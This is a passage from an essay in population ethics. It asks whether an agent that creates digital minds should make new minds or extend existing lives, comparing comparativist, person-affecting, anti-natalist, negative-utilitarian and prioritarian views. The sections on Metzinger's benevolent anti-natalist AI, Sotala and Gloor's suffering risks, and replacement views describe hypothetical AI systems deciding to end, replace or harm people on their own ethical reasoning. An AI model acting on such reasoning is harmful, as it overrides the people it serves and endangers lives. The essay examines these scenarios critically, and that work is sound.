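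Arrhenius answers the charge of contradiction by defining an outcome partly by its alternatives, so the same lives with different options available make a different outcome. He also considers the objection that nobody can list every available outcome, and replies that other theories need the same list to find the best act. They do, but under comparativism a forgotten option can also change how the remaining ones compare with each other, which it can't on the total view. A comparativist agent with a huge range of possible designs and allocations would therefore have to be much more careful about overlooking options.

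In a related problem, three outcomes contain equal numbers of people. The x-people have welfare of 10 each in the first and 6 each in the second, while the third contains y-people with 5 each instead. With $c = 1$, the second outcome is worth $6 - 4 = 2$ per person and the third is worth 5. Comparativism therefore favours the third outcome over the second, although everyone in the second is better off. This would be especially odd if the x-people had only a remote chance of getting 10. Arrhenius suggests measuring harm by expected welfare. If aiming for 10 gives the x-people a 10% chance of getting it and a 90% chance of not existing, their expected welfare is 1, so the agent doesn't harm them by choosing a certain 8.

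### Inequality and large numbers

Arrhenius also describes a country considering a new energy policy. The policy would lengthen present citizens' lives, but its waste would shorten the lives of future citizens. Without the policy, different people would exist in the future, and they would live as long as the present citizens. Suppose the two generations are equal in size, with welfare of 12 and 8 per person under the policy and 10 and 10 without it. The totals are the same, and only the outcome without the policy is equal. But present citizens lose 2 each without the policy, so under comparativism with $c = 1$ that outcome has a value of 18, compared with 20 for the policy. The policy would still have the higher value if future citizens had only 7.

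A defender can reply that avoiding harm is worth some loss of welfare and equality. Arrhenius accepts that this is coherent but finds it an odd result for people who favour long lives, because the policy can shorten the average life and make lifespans less equal.

His other main case challenges comparativism's support for extension. In one outcome, ten existing people have long lives with a welfare of 10 each, for a value of 100. In the other, the same ten have short lives with a welfare of 1 each, and 200 new people also have 1 each. The existing people have a total welfare of 10 but lose 9 each, so they contribute $10 - 90 = -80$. The new people add 200, for a total value of 120. Comparativism therefore favours 210 short lives over ten long ones.

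A larger penalty only raises the number of new people needed. Let $n$ existing people have $u_1$ in the first outcome and $u_2$ in the second, and let $h$ be the penalty for each person's loss. The second outcome is better whenever the number of new people exceeds

$$\frac{n(u_1 - u_2 + h)}{u_2}.$$

With $h = 9$, the threshold is 180, and doubling $h$ raises it to 270. Enough newcomers can outweigh any finite penalty, as long as their lives are worth living.

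The agent could instead give harm absolute priority over welfare, so that no number of newcomers could outweigh any loss. Suppose an energy policy would spare one existing person a pinprick but lead to a vast number of future people with lives barely worth living. Without the policy, the same number of different people would have excellent lives. An agent that gave harm absolute priority would choose the policy. Arrhenius concludes that comparativism has unacceptable implications in cases like this one if comparative harm has great weight, and gives extension very little support if it has little weight. A middling weight may match most people's judgements in small cases, but it won't protect existing minds from an agent that can create billions of new ones.

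### Lewis's roulette

Lewis argues that comparativism can also rule out options that are better for existing people and contain much more welfare. In his "blissful addition roulette", person a has a welfare of 10 if the agent creates nobody. The agent could instead raise a's welfare to 11 and create three people, one with a welfare of 10 and two with 1. The agent can choose which of the three has the welfare of 10.

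Creating the three people gives a total welfare of 23. But each of the two less fortunate people could have had 10, so the harm is 18 and, with $c = 1$, the value is 5. If the agent creates nobody, a has 10 and could have had 11, so the harm is 1 and the value is 9. The agent should therefore create nobody. If only one of the three could have had the best life, giving it to that person would harm nobody, and creating the three would be better, with a value of 23 rather than 9.

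Adding more people makes this worse. Suppose there are $D$ possible newcomers and any one of them can have the life worth 10. Leaving person a aside, the newcomers' total welfare is $10 + (D-1)$ and the total harm is $9(D-1)$, so the value is $18 - 8D$, which falls without limit as $D$ grows. Lewis points out that even a population with terrible lives can then be the better choice, if none of its members appears in the other options. Changing $c$ doesn't help, because a larger gap between the best life and the others produces the same result. This seems a serious problem for an agent that creates digital minds, since it could usually give the best hardware to any of them.

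Lewis considers measuring harm against a mind's average welfare across the options in which it exists, instead of its best. This solves the roulette case but can rank an outcome above another with much more total welfare. In one set of 100 outcomes, the same 100 people always exist, and a different person has welfare 10 in each outcome while the rest have 1. In another set of 99 outcomes, 99 other people always exist, and a different person has 100 in each outcome while the rest have 1. The averaging version assigns a value of 100.09 to each outcome in the first set and 100 to each in the second, although their total welfare is 109 and 198 respectively.

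He takes this to show that the revised view would favour imposing a large loss on an existing person to create someone new. That doesn't follow, because he has stipulated that nobody appears in both sets. If the same 99 people appeared in both, their averages would change, and the outcomes with more welfare would rank much higher. The averaging version is therefore less vulnerable than he suggests, though the example still shows that it can favour giving up a lot of welfare when no one gains from it.

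How comparativism combines its two parts is also open to question. In *The Dual Reason-Giving Force of Welfare* (accepted by a journal in November 2025), Harney discusses theories on which both a person's level of welfare and their gains and losses give us reasons. One approach adds up each kind of reason across everybody, then combines the two totals. Harney objects that, if someone's gain or loss is large enough, this approach gives us reasons to create an unhappy person instead of a happy one. Comparativism has this structure. Suppose an existing mind has welfare of 10 if the agent creates a mind at −3, and 4 if it creates a different mind at 5. Total welfare is higher with the happy mind, by 9 to 7. Comparativism deducts 6 for the existing mind's loss and so favours creating the unhappy mind, by 7 to 3. Harney also explores combining the two kinds of reason for each individual first.

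### When the options share no minds

Person-affecting reasons for limiting the number of minds depend on someone existing under more than one option. Many choices about the future don't meet this condition. A girl who has a child at 14 has a different child from the one she would have had later. The first child may have a hard start, but it is not worse off for having been born, since it could not have been born later. Derek Parfit made this famous as the non-identity problem, in which a choice can lead to worse lives without making anyone worse off.

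Suppose all existing minds will soon be gone, and the agent can use its 1,000 units to create either 100 minds or 368 entirely different ones. A strict person-affecting view gives the agent no reason to prefer either option. Under comparativism, neither option harms anyone, so the one with more total welfare is better, which is the larger population (368 versus 230). As Arrhenius notes, comparativism also implies that for any such population of 200-year lives, some larger population of 50-year lives would be better.

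The same is true of the pure case if the people who live for 200 years in outcome B are not the x-people from outcome A. Extending lives then loses its advantage, although the lengths of the lives and their welfare have not changed. An agent that starts digital minds from random settings could produce this change by using different settings in one of its plans. It is hard to believe that the choice of settings could determine whether longer lives are better.

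Wide person-affecting views match people who exist in one outcome with different people in another. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham defends a harm-minimising view of this kind, which he presents as solving both the non-identity problem and the mere addition paradox. Suppose an agent can create either Amy, with a welfare of 1, or Bobby, with a welfare of 100. On his view, the two count as counterparts, and the agent must create Bobby. Narrow views don't match different people and permit either choice.

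Thornley argues that both kinds of view fail. Against narrow views, he takes the choice between creating Amy at 1 and creating Bobby at 100, and adds an option to create both at 10. If the agent may still create Amy alone, it may give her a tenth of the well-being she could have had, even though the better option for her would also add another good life. If it may create both, it may cut Bobby from 100 to 10 for the sake of a mediocre life for Amy, which even the total view forbids. If it may only create Bobby, then adding an option that is itself wrong has made it wrong to create Amy alone. The last answer seems the least objectionable, at least for someone who already accepts that the available options can affect how outcomes compare.

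He argues against wide views by splitting the choice in two. The agent first decides whether to create Amy, and later whether to create Bobby. Each decision is optional on its own, so it seems the agent may create Amy and then decline to create Bobby. But if one switch controlled both decisions, and the agent had to create exactly one of them, creating Amy would be wrong. A software agent could therefore make the same result permissible by issuing two commands instead of one.

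The wide view could avoid this by considering past choices, but then someone who once declined to have a very happy child might not be permitted to have a slightly less happy one years later. Thornley concludes that we are required to create people with good lives when all else is equal. A defender could instead accept that past choices matter, as people do when they stick to a plan. *The Interpersonal Comparative View of Welfare* examines a position between the narrow and wide views and rejects it as unsound.

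### Benign addition and replacement

The mere addition paradox is also a problem for views that give priority to existing people. The blog post *Repugnance and replacement* uses a version from the philosopher Michael Huemer. In outcome A, one million people each have a welfare of 100. In A+, the same million each have 101, and 99 million others each have 1. In Z, all 100 million each have 3. Huemer calls the step from A to A+ "benign addition".

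In the post's next case, the additional people could be much better off than the existing ones. In a new outcome A, there are eight billion existing humans and a trillion future humans, all with a welfare of 1,000. In A+, they all have 2,000, and ten trillion artificial minds, each with a welfare of 1, serve them. In B, someone kills the existing humans early, leaving them with 10 each, and the future humans are never born. A trillion more artificial minds exist instead, and all eleven trillion have a welfare of 10,000 each.

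| View | Best of A, A+ and Z | Best of A, A+ and B |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism and narrow necessitarianism | A+ | A+ |
| Dasgupta's two-step view | A | A |
| Harm-minimising | A | B |
| Weak actualism | Z | B |
| Comparativism with $c = 1$ | Z | B |

Weak actualism permits an option only if no other option would be better for the people who would exist if it were chosen. The verdicts for comparativism follow from the formula above, and the others come from *Repugnance and replacement*. By these verdicts, several views that seem to protect existing people would let the agent kill and replace them if the new minds were happy enough.

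A harm-minimising view that doesn't match different people favours A in a straight choice between A and B, because B harms the existing humans and A harms nobody. Strangely, adding A+ as an option reverses this preference, because A then leaves a trillion future humans with 1,000 less than they could have had. That harm is far greater than the harm B does to the eight billion existing humans, so the view now favours killing them.

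Presentism and narrow necessitarianism avoid replacement but choose A+, in which most minds have lives barely worth living so that a minority can be better off. *Repugnance and replacement* favours a view based on the work of Partha Dasgupta. On this view, the agent first rules out any outcome that is worse than another with the same number of people. It then chooses the remaining outcome that is best for the people who exist under every option. In the first case, the agent rules out A+ because Z is better and has the same number of people. A is better than Z for the original million, so the agent creates nobody. An agent that expected the new people to have equal claims once they existed would also create nobody, because it would foresee that choosing A+ would lead it to choose Z.

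This version of the view is fragile, as the post acknowledges. If Z contained one more person, it would no longer have the same number of people as A+ and couldn't rule A+ out. The agent would then choose A+. The post suggests ruling out any outcome that several axiologies all rank below another, which would allow comparisons between populations of different sizes. Someone would still have to decide which axiologies to include.

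The post also gives some reasons to accept replacement. Most people think the present generation should make sacrifices to give later generations better lives, even if those sacrifices change who will be born. It is unclear why this should be different if the later generations are artificial minds. But the existing humans in B lose almost everything, and the post allows that this may be too unfair to them. A rule against killing would stop the agent from bringing about B, however it ranked the outcomes. The rule would not by itself require the agent to extend anyone's life, so an agent that favoured replacement could still let existing minds die at the end of their normal lifespans and give their resources to happier ones.

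## Suffering-focused and anti-natalist views

On a strict person-affecting view, creating a happy mind is no improvement because it is better for nobody. By the same reasoning, creating a miserable mind seems to be no loss, so the view gives the agent no reason to avoid starting a mind that will spend its whole life in agony. Some early defenders of such views replied that we could end the life as soon as it began. McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, points out that this isn't always possible before the person has suffered greatly. A digital mind would be easier to stop, but someone would first have to notice that it was suffering.

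### The procreation asymmetry

Most people accept only half of the person-affecting position. They think that we have a reason not to create someone whose life would be miserable, but that the happiness of a future life is no reason to create it. McMahan named this pair of claims the Asymmetry in 1981.

In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) argues that utilitarianism never requires anyone to have a child just because the child would be happy. He imagines a king who promises the people of Fervia that they will soon be happier, then annexes a city of very happy Martians. Average happiness rises, but no Fervian is happier. Narveson thinks a couple make the same mistake if they expect to increase general happiness by having a happy child. The child didn't exist before, so it hasn't become happier, and nobody else has gained.

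Narveson explains the other half of the Asymmetry by looking at how people break duties. Suppose an agent has a duty to make everyone as happy as possible. If it creates no new mind, there is none it has failed to make happy, but if it creates a miserable one, it has caused that mind to suffer. He compares this to promising, since we have to keep our promises but needn't make as many as we can. He later described his main point as a contrast between "making people happy" and "making happy people".

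The comparison with promises is questionable. Keeping a promise matters because someone made it, but a happy life seems good for whoever lives it, even if no one owed it to them. The philosopher Timothy Sprigge objected that if a miserable child has grounds for complaint, a happy child has grounds for gratitude.

To see how restrictive the Asymmetry could be, suppose a new mind has a 99% chance of a lifetime welfare of 80 and a 1% chance of −50. The total view values this prospect at $79.2 - 0.5 = 78.7$. If good lives count for nothing, its value is

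$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times (-50) = -0.5.$$

The result is the same if the good life is worth 8,000 instead of 80. If the chance of misery is one in a million, the value is −0.00005, which still counts against creation. A new mind can never score above zero, so any reason to create it must come from its effects on others. In *The production of children as a problem of utilitarian ethics*, Vetter (1969) similarly held that, as far as the child's own welfare is concerned, it is better to have no children. He still recommended this after taking the parents' welfare into account.

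This calculation applies the Asymmetry to each possible outcome separately. McMahan thinks the Asymmetry has to let happiness cancel suffering within a single life, even though happiness gives no reason to create that life. Otherwise every birth would need an excuse, because every life contains some pain. A life with 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering therefore counts as neutral, not as −10. A defender could also let happiness in one outcome of the gamble cancel suffering in the other, since either outcome would happen to the same mind. The agent would then be free to create that mind. This defence is less convincing if the agent creates 1,000 such minds, because about ten of them will be miserable and will get nothing from the happiness of the others.

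McMahan admits that he can't explain why happiness in a new life should offset the suffering in it but give no reason to create that life. Many people think harming someone is worse than failing to benefit them, but that only makes benefits count for less. This view supports what he calls the Weak Asymmetry, on which a good life gives a reason to create someone, but a weaker one than the reason an equally bad life gives against it. If good lives count at a tenth of their welfare, the mind in the example is worth $7.92 - 0.5 = 7.42$, and the agent should create it. The agent should decline only if good lives count at less than about 0.6% of their welfare. In *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives* (2013), McMahan argues that creating someone with a good life benefits them, and that there is a moral reason to do so.

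Chappell suggests in *Rethinking the Asymmetry* that people reject a duty to procreate because it would demand so much of them. Pregnancy alone is arguably more demanding than giving up a kidney. If he is right, the intuition that there is no such duty is a poor guide for an agent that can copy a mind in seconds. Philosophers also disagree about cases in which nobody bears a burden. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one with a million equally happy ones. Narveson, who quotes Smart, considered this preference a matter of taste.

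### Benatar's argument

The philosopher David Benatar holds that it is always immoral to bring sentient life into existence, as Farsight's *The case for anti-natalism* reports. His best-known argument, from *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), has four premises:

1. The presence of pain is bad.
2. The presence of pleasure is good.
3. The absence of pain is good, even if nobody exists to enjoy it.
4. The absence of pleasure is not bad, unless it deprives somebody who exists.

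Benatar argues that if a mind never exists, the pain it avoids counts in favour of that outcome, but the pleasure it misses doesn't count against it. He concludes that coming into existence is a harm whenever the life contains any pain. On this view pleasure can't cancel pain, so a life with 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering is a harm. Even a thousand joyful years with one pinprick would be a harm, though perhaps a tiny one.

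Benatar supports the third and fourth premises by pointing to judgements they explain. For example, people are sorry to hear about suffering in a distant country, but nobody mourns the happy people who might have lived on an empty island. However, the two premises use different standards. If an absence matters only when it affects somebody, then the absence of pain isn't good when nobody exists to be free of it. If an absence can matter without affecting anybody, then the absence of pleasure could be bad too. McMahan similarly argues that if not creating a happy person isn't a failure to benefit anyone, then not creating a miserable person doesn't spare anyone harm.

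Benatar can reply that different standards are justified if they fit our judgements best. But the Weak Asymmetry and Chappell's point about burdens explain many of the same judgements without implying that a pinprick can make a wonderful life a harm.

He also argues that most people overestimate how good their lives are, because they adapt to bad conditions and remember good experiences more easily than bad ones. This is a claim about human psychology, so it might not apply to a mind designed differently.

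### Negative utilitarianism

Negative utilitarianism gives reducing suffering priority over increasing happiness, whoever is affected. The strong version ignores happiness. A weaker version multiplies suffering by the weight $\lambda$, so creating the mind with 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering is an improvement if $\lambda$ is below 9. A "lexical" version counts happiness only when comparing outcomes with equal suffering. A "lexical threshold" version lets happiness outweigh ordinary suffering but not the most extreme kind.

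The threshold version can be very restrictive when the agent creates many minds. Suppose each new mind has a one-in-a-million chance of suffering beyond the threshold. If the agent creates a billion minds, about a thousand will suffer that much, and no amount of happiness among the others can make up for it.

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes some of the intuitions behind these views. One is that nothing can counterbalance torture. Another, found in Buddhism and Epicureanism, is that happiness is the absence of suffering, and that pleasure helps only by relieving a craving. If the second is right, creating a mind so that it can feel pleasure is like making someone thirsty so that they can enjoy a drink.

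Even on the strong version, the agent might create some minds to prevent suffering elsewhere. A mind that suffers 2 units but prevents 5 would be worth creating.

### Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Metzinger (2017) imagines an AI that surpasses humans in every field, including moral reasoning. People accept it as an authority, and it respects the values they gave it, including maximising happiness. It studies sentient life and finds that humans and other animals suffer much more than they realise, and that their lives are almost always negative on balance. It also finds that suffering and happiness aren't symmetrical, because suffering involves an urgent need for change and a loss of control.

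People think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier. The AI infers that they value minimising suffering more than maximising happiness. It also knows that nobody can suffer from not existing, so it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. Humans can't accept this because of their "existence bias", an evolved drive to go on existing at almost any cost. The AI then decides to act benevolently.

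Metzinger claims that an AI could conceivably become anti-natalist for purely ethical reasons, without any fault in its goals, but he doesn't predict that this will happen or give it a probability. The AI in his scenario is only trying to make human values consistent, so he doesn't assume that there are objective moral facts for it to discover. He adds that anti-natalists generally don't demand that anyone be killed, though their position implies that humanity should peacefully end its own existence. He also accepts that his premise about the amount of suffering might be false, or that people might make it false with meditation, drugs or neurotechnology. In what he calls "Scenario 2", the AI instead helps humans overcome suffering, though wild animals would still suffer.

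Even if the factual premise is true, the AI's claim that non-existence is in a future being's interest is doubtful, because if nobody can suffer from not existing, nobody can benefit from it either. The AI could say instead that a world without those beings would contain less suffering. But someone who also values happiness could agree and still want those beings to exist.

Gloor objects in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* that the result depends on how the AI's creators define ethics. If the AI infers people's values from their choices, it will never conclude that their wish to go on living is a bias. If it works out what better-informed people would want, it has to resolve conflicts among their values, which it could do in many ways. Gloor also thinks Metzinger leaves out people's life goals, which matter as well as their experiences. These objections mean that an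 anti-natalist conclusion might be better evidence of how the AI was instructed than of what is good for anyone. They don't refute Metzinger, who claims only that the scenario is conceivable.

### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Sotala and Gloor are concerned about outcomes with severe suffering that far exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. They cite Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support $10^{25}$ minds. If one in a billion of those minds had a hellish life, there would be $10^{16}$ hellish lives, or roughly 100,000 for every human who has ever lived.

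A superintelligent AI could cause suffering in several ways. It might give its worker programs the capacity for pain if that were the most efficient way to control them. It might mistreat conscious minds in simulations it runs. Or it might have almost the right values, with one flaw that turned an intended utopia into something terrible.

An agent that maximises total welfare might even accept such suffering knowingly. Bostrom estimates that each second of delay in settling space loses $10^{14}$ potential lives. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a utilitarian AI that took this figure literally might use suffering robots if painless ones would take longer to design. By that arithmetic, it could create a trillion robots to save one second, even if each suffered almost enough to cancel out the welfare of 100 good lives.

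They don't estimate how likely these outcomes are, but they discuss Carl Shulman's argument that even a slight bias towards benevolence could lead advanced civilisations to produce more happiness than suffering, provided that the two take equal resources to produce. That would reassure an agent with the total view, but less so one that gives suffering priority, because a vast number of minds could still be in agony.

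The risk of creating minds that suffer gives the agent a reason to create fewer at first, since copying a mind also copies its defects. Suppose there is a 1% chance that minds of a new design will suffer in a way that shows up only after a year. Starting a million copies at once would carry a 1% chance of making a million minds suffer, but if the agent runs ten copies for a year first, at most ten will suffer before it finds the problem.

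Metzinger has long argued for a stronger restriction, a moratorium on attempts to create artificial consciousness. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, reports that in 2021 Metzinger proposed one lasting until at least 2050. Sotala and Gloor instead recommend research on what causes suffering, and AI designs that fail safely. They warn against simply giving an AI the fallback goal of reducing suffering, because other AIs could then control it by threatening to create suffering.

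### Whether the agent should end existing lives

The Asymmetry is compatible with life extension. It concerns the creation of minds, and Narveson's version also requires making existing people as happy as possible. In Arrhenius's pure case, this favours letting the x-people live for 200 years over creating the y-people. Benatar, in a claim McMahan quotes, sets a lower standard for a life to be worth continuing than for it to be worth starting. An agent with Benatar's view could therefore refuse to create anyone while keeping existing minds alive for centuries.

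Strong negative utilitarianism doesn't make this distinction. If every year of life contains some suffering, the 200-year lives and the two generations of 100-year lives contain the same amount of it, and it would be better to let the x-people die at 100 and create nobody. It would be better still if they had died painlessly at 50. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart, who introduced the term "negative utilitarianism", objected that the view would oblige a ruler to destroy humanity if he could do it instantly and painlessly.

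David Pearce, a negative utilitarian, replies that nobody could plan or carry out such a thing without causing distress. That may be true of a human ruler, but it is a weak safeguard against an AI that could act without warning. He also argues that only humans or their successors could relieve the suffering of wild animals, which gives the AI a reason to keep some capable minds, but perhaps not many. Other defenders add a theory of rights, or say that people who want to reduce suffering should cooperate with those who have other values. A right not to be killed would protect existing minds more reliably, but it isn't part of negative utilitarianism. Simon Knutsson notes that the total view has a similar problem, since it can favour replacing humanity.

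Christopher Belshaw defends a form of anti-natalism that sometimes favours killing. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, explains that for Belshaw, death is bad only for those who want to go on living, and future pleasures can't offset pain unless the individual desires them. On this view, there is a reason to kill infants and many animals, who lack these desires, for their own sake, although other people's interests may override it. A digital mind's protection from being killed would depend on whether its designer gave it a desire to go on living.

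McMahan replies that we can have a reason to provide goods that nobody yet wants. If we could ensure, without sacrificing anything, that an infant would have a better life if it reached the age of 30, we would have some reason to do so, although the infant can't desire that future. Belshaw also accepts that it can be rational to undergo a painful operation to live longer. McMahan asks why benefits should outweigh suffering in that case but count for nothing when the one who would enjoy them doesn't yet desire them.

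### Minds designed without suffering

Pearce has suggested that minds could be motivated by "gradients of bliss", so that they would respond to greater and lesser pleasure without ever suffering. Metzinger thinks governments should fund research into whether a self-conscious AI could reliably avoid suffering.

The arguments against creation would not apply to such minds, but on the strictest views there would still be no reason to create them for their own sake. Sotala and Gloor note that for Benatar and the philosopher Christoph Fehige, adding a life is neutral at best, and only if it contains no suffering or frustrated preferences. The condition about preferences could exclude a blissful mind with unfulfilled ambitions.

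Weaker views would give a completely different answer for minds that don't suffer. For these minds, $\lambda$ makes no difference and happiness counts in full, so the agent would have the same reason as a total utilitarian to create large numbers of them. Gloor would also accept small amounts of suffering, such as a climber's fear and aching muscles, in a future that people with many different values could support. He thinks the need for broad support probably rules out universal anti-natalism but is compatible with Metzinger's Scenario 2.

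The agent would also need to be confident that the design worked. Suppose a mind will have either 100 units of happiness or, if the engineers have made a mistake, 100 units of suffering. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the agent should create it only if the chance of a mistake is below about 0.1%.

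## One long life or several short ones with equal welfare

Suppose an agent can produce a fixed amount of welfare, free of suffering, and must decide only how many lives to divide it among. The number of lives makes no difference on the total view. The average and critical-level views favour fewer lives, and comparativism favours whoever already exists. Prioritarianism favours more lives with less welfare in each.

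If $f$ in the prioritarian formula $\sum f(u_i)$ is the square root, one life with a welfare of 100 counts for 10. Two lives that each have a welfare of 50 count for about 7.07 apiece, or 14.1 together.

| Lives | Welfare each | Total welfare | Prioritarian value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

If every year of life has a welfare of 1, the first row is one life of 100 years and the last is 100 lives of one year each.

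### Lewis's argument against life extension

Lewis uses this formula to argue that life extension is immoral. The argument runs as follows:

1. The universe can support only a finite amount of lifespan.
2. We should distribute it by an "Impersonal Prioritarian Principle", on which welfare counts for more when it goes to the worse off, and it doesn't matter which particular people exist.
3. It is therefore better to give a span of life in small parts to many people than in large parts to a few who already have lives worth living.
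4. Life extension does the opposite.
5. Life extension is therefore immoral.

The first premise rests on a physical limit that better farming, settlement of other stars and simulated minds would raise but not remove. Lewis says it makes no difference whether the minds are human, animal or artificial. The fourth premise is less secure for humans. People don't wait for someone to die before having children, so one person who lives an extra century might not prevent anyone else from living. Lewis replies that if many people live longer, they will unavoidably prevent others from living. The objection doesn't apply to an agent with a fixed budget of resources, because a unit used to keep an old mind running can't also run a new one.

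The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Lewis explains it with an idea from the philosopher Nils Holtug, which divides a person's lifetime welfare into units and gives each unit slightly less weight than the one before. A new life starts with the units that count most, while someone who has had 80 good years has already had those units. If the value of a life is the square root of its total welfare, and each year adds 1 unit of welfare, another 80 years for that person add $\sqrt{160}-\sqrt{80}$, or 3.7. A new life of 80 years adds 8.9, and even a new life of 14 years adds slightly more than the extension.

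A prioritarian agent would also give up some total welfare to create more lives. Two lives with a welfare of 26 each have a combined value of 10.2, which is more than the value of one life at 100, although total welfare is almost halved. Lewis accepts this and calls the general version a "super-repugnant conclusion": for any very happy population, some much larger one is better even though it contains less total welfare. He thinks that halving British incomes to have twice as many Britons would be a good deal.

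In the 1,000-unit example, the agent should add minds until each has a welfare of 0.5, compared with 1 on the total view. That gives about 607 minds with a total welfare of 303, instead of 368 minds with a total welfare of 368. The original 100 minds would keep less than a quarter of their initial welfare.

### Whether new minds have priority

People usually defend prioritarianism by saying that those who are badly off have the strongest claim to help. A mind that doesn't exist isn't badly off and has no claim to anything. The formula still gives it priority, because $f$ is steepest near zero, where every new life starts.

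Lewis discusses a case in which this looks wrong. Most people would rather give one more healthy year to a 20-year-old than create an infant who will die at the age of one. If both years have a welfare of 1, the infant's year is worth 1 under the square root and the 20-year-old's is worth 0.11. Lewis hopes to explain most people's preference by the low value of infancy.

The result also depends on measuring how well off people are over their whole lives. Lewis notes that giving priority to whoever is worse off at the moment of choice would tend to support rejuvenation, since the old suffer more disability than the young. He rejects that version because it would favour frail 120-year-olds over 10-year-olds for life-saving treatment. For digital minds that don't age, it would give equal weight to every year with the same welfare, whoever lived it, so one long life and several short ones would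 count equally.

There is some evidence that people share Lewis's whole-life view. In his "house fire" case, a sickly 20-year-old and a healthy 80-year-old would each live another ten years if rescued, and Lewis finds it intuitive to save the younger. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu (2025) reports a survey about ventilators in which the public strongly preferred saving the younger of two patients, even when both would gain the same number of years. Savulescu suggests that the younger patient deserves more because they have had less life. But everyone in these cases already exists, so the cases support giving spare processor time to the agent's youngest minds and leave open whether it should create new ones.

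### The existence lottery

Lewis has a second argument for readers who want someone to have a complaint against life extension. He imagines a meeting behind a "veil of ignorance", the device John Rawls used to make people choose principles without knowing their own position in society. One party attends for every possible person. The parties agree on how the people who exist should behave, and then a lottery assigns each party to a possible person. The party lives that person's life if the person exists, and otherwise never exists.

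In the smallest version there are ten parties. Either one of them lives for 700 years and the other nine never exist, or all ten live for 70 years each. Lewis thinks the parties would choose the ten lives, since a certain 70 years is better than a one-in-ten chance of 700.

This choice depends on who attends the meeting. If only the people who will actually exist attend, they would choose the single long life, because each of them gets 700 years under the first policy and 70 under the second. The argument therefore works only if the possible people also attend and have something to lose.

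Lewis gives two arguments for including people who never exist in the comparison. He compares welfare to a bank balance: someone who never opened an account has zero in that bank, even though there is no empty account. He also argues that a guardian angel who wants what is best for a particular person would choose a good life for them over no life, so non-existence is worse for that person. But Broome's objection to such comparisons still applies, because if nine of the ten people never exist, there is nobody for the angels to protect and nobody who has lost anything.

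*Reasons and Reproduction* describes a "two-tier" view, on which there is a reason to create a well-off person and a reason to do what is better for existing people, but the two differ in strength. In the earlier comparison, a new 80-year life added 8.9 and an extension added 3.7, so an agent that discounts its reason to create should extend the existing life if that reason has less than about 41% of full strength. In *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, Pummer asks whether public-health statistics should count years lost by never existing alongside years lost by early death, and whether the two should have equal weight, as the lottery assumes.

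The lottery also gives less independent support than it seems to. Suppose there are $M$ parties and $Y$ years of life to share out, and that a life of $T$ years is worth $g(T)$ to whoever gets it. There will be $Y/T$ lives, so each party's expected value is

$$\frac{Y}{MT}\,g(T) = \frac{Y}{M}\times\frac{g(T)}{T}.$$

Only $g(T)/T$ depends on the lifespan. Under the impersonal formula, the agent maximises the same expression with $f$ of lifetime welfare in place of $g$. So the parties will prefer short lives only if $g$ rises more slowly than the number of years. If that is because later years are less good, then 700 years don't contain ten times the welfare of 70, and the totals are no longer equal. If it is because the parties are cautious about welfare itself, then their caution has the same effect as the concave $f$ in the impersonal formula. A party who cared only about expected welfare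 would be indifferent between one long life and several short ones with the same total.

### Logan's sprint

The table at the start of this section also leads to Logan's sprint, Lewis's objection that his own argument seems to favour lives lasting microseconds. If the value of each life is the square root of its welfare, dividing a welfare of 100 equally among $n$ lives gives a total value of $10\sqrt{n}$, which grows without limit as $n$ increases.

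His reply treats early life as partly an investment in the far greater goods of adulthood, so that lifetime welfare at first grows much faster than lifespan. With the square root, one life of length $2T$ beats two lives of length $T$ only if it contains more than four times the welfare of either shorter life.

Suppose that the first 20 years of a life are worth nothing, each later year adds 1 to its welfare, and the value of a life is the square root of its welfare. A 50-year life has a welfare of 30 and a 25-year life has 5, so one 50-year life is better than two 25-year lives. A 100-year life has a welfare of 80, which is less than four times 30, so two 50-year lives are better than one 100-year life. More generally, if a life with welfare $u$ has value $f(u)=u^a$, where a smaller $a$ gives more priority to the worse off, the best lifespan for a fixed total of life-years is $20/(1-a)$ years.

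| Priority to the worse off | $a$ | Best lifespan in years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (square root) | 0.5 | 40 |
| Moderate | 0.75 | 80 |
| Slight | 0.9 | 200 |
| None (total view) | 1 | No limit |

Yearly welfare never declines in this example, yet every row except the last gives a finite lifespan. So with strong priority to the worse off, Lewis doesn't have to concede that lives should be much longer if later years are as good as earlier ones.

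The reply works only if infancy is worth almost nothing. If a childhood year is worth a tenth of an adult one, one life of 40 years has a welfare of 22 and a prioritarian value of 4.7. Forty infants who live for a year each have a combined welfare of only 4, but a value of 12.6. Weaker priority avoids this result. With $a=0.9$, the single life has a value of 16.2 and the forty infants 5.0. But the best adult lifespan in that example is then 180 years, which makes the argument a case for life extension. Lewis needs a degree of priority strong enough to rule out very long lives and weak enough to rule out very short ones, and he doesn't say what it is. He does note that he couldn't give this reply if the worst off had absolute priority.

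### The lifespan Lewis recommends

Lewis consults his own choices in the existence lottery rather than a formula. He might accept a one-in-three chance of 60 years over 20 years for certain. He is less willing to give up 40 certain years for an even chance of 80, and he would take 60 years for certain over a three-in-four chance of 80. Each pair offers the same expected number of years, so these answers imply that, for him, a life's value per year is highest at some length between 20 and 80 years. He settles on lives of 50 to 60 years, with a third more people alive.

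He concludes from this that medicine should aim at comfort instead of longevity, except for the young, and that governments might even spend part of the health budget on promoting smoking, alcohol and fatty food. He also warns that cognitive biases probably distort such thought experiments. For example, someone who compares 60 years with 80 is likely to picture the last 20 as years of declining health. Their judgement is therefore weak evidence about a life in which health never declines, which is the kind of life Lewis set out to consider and the kind a digital mind might have.

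### Why extension might still be better

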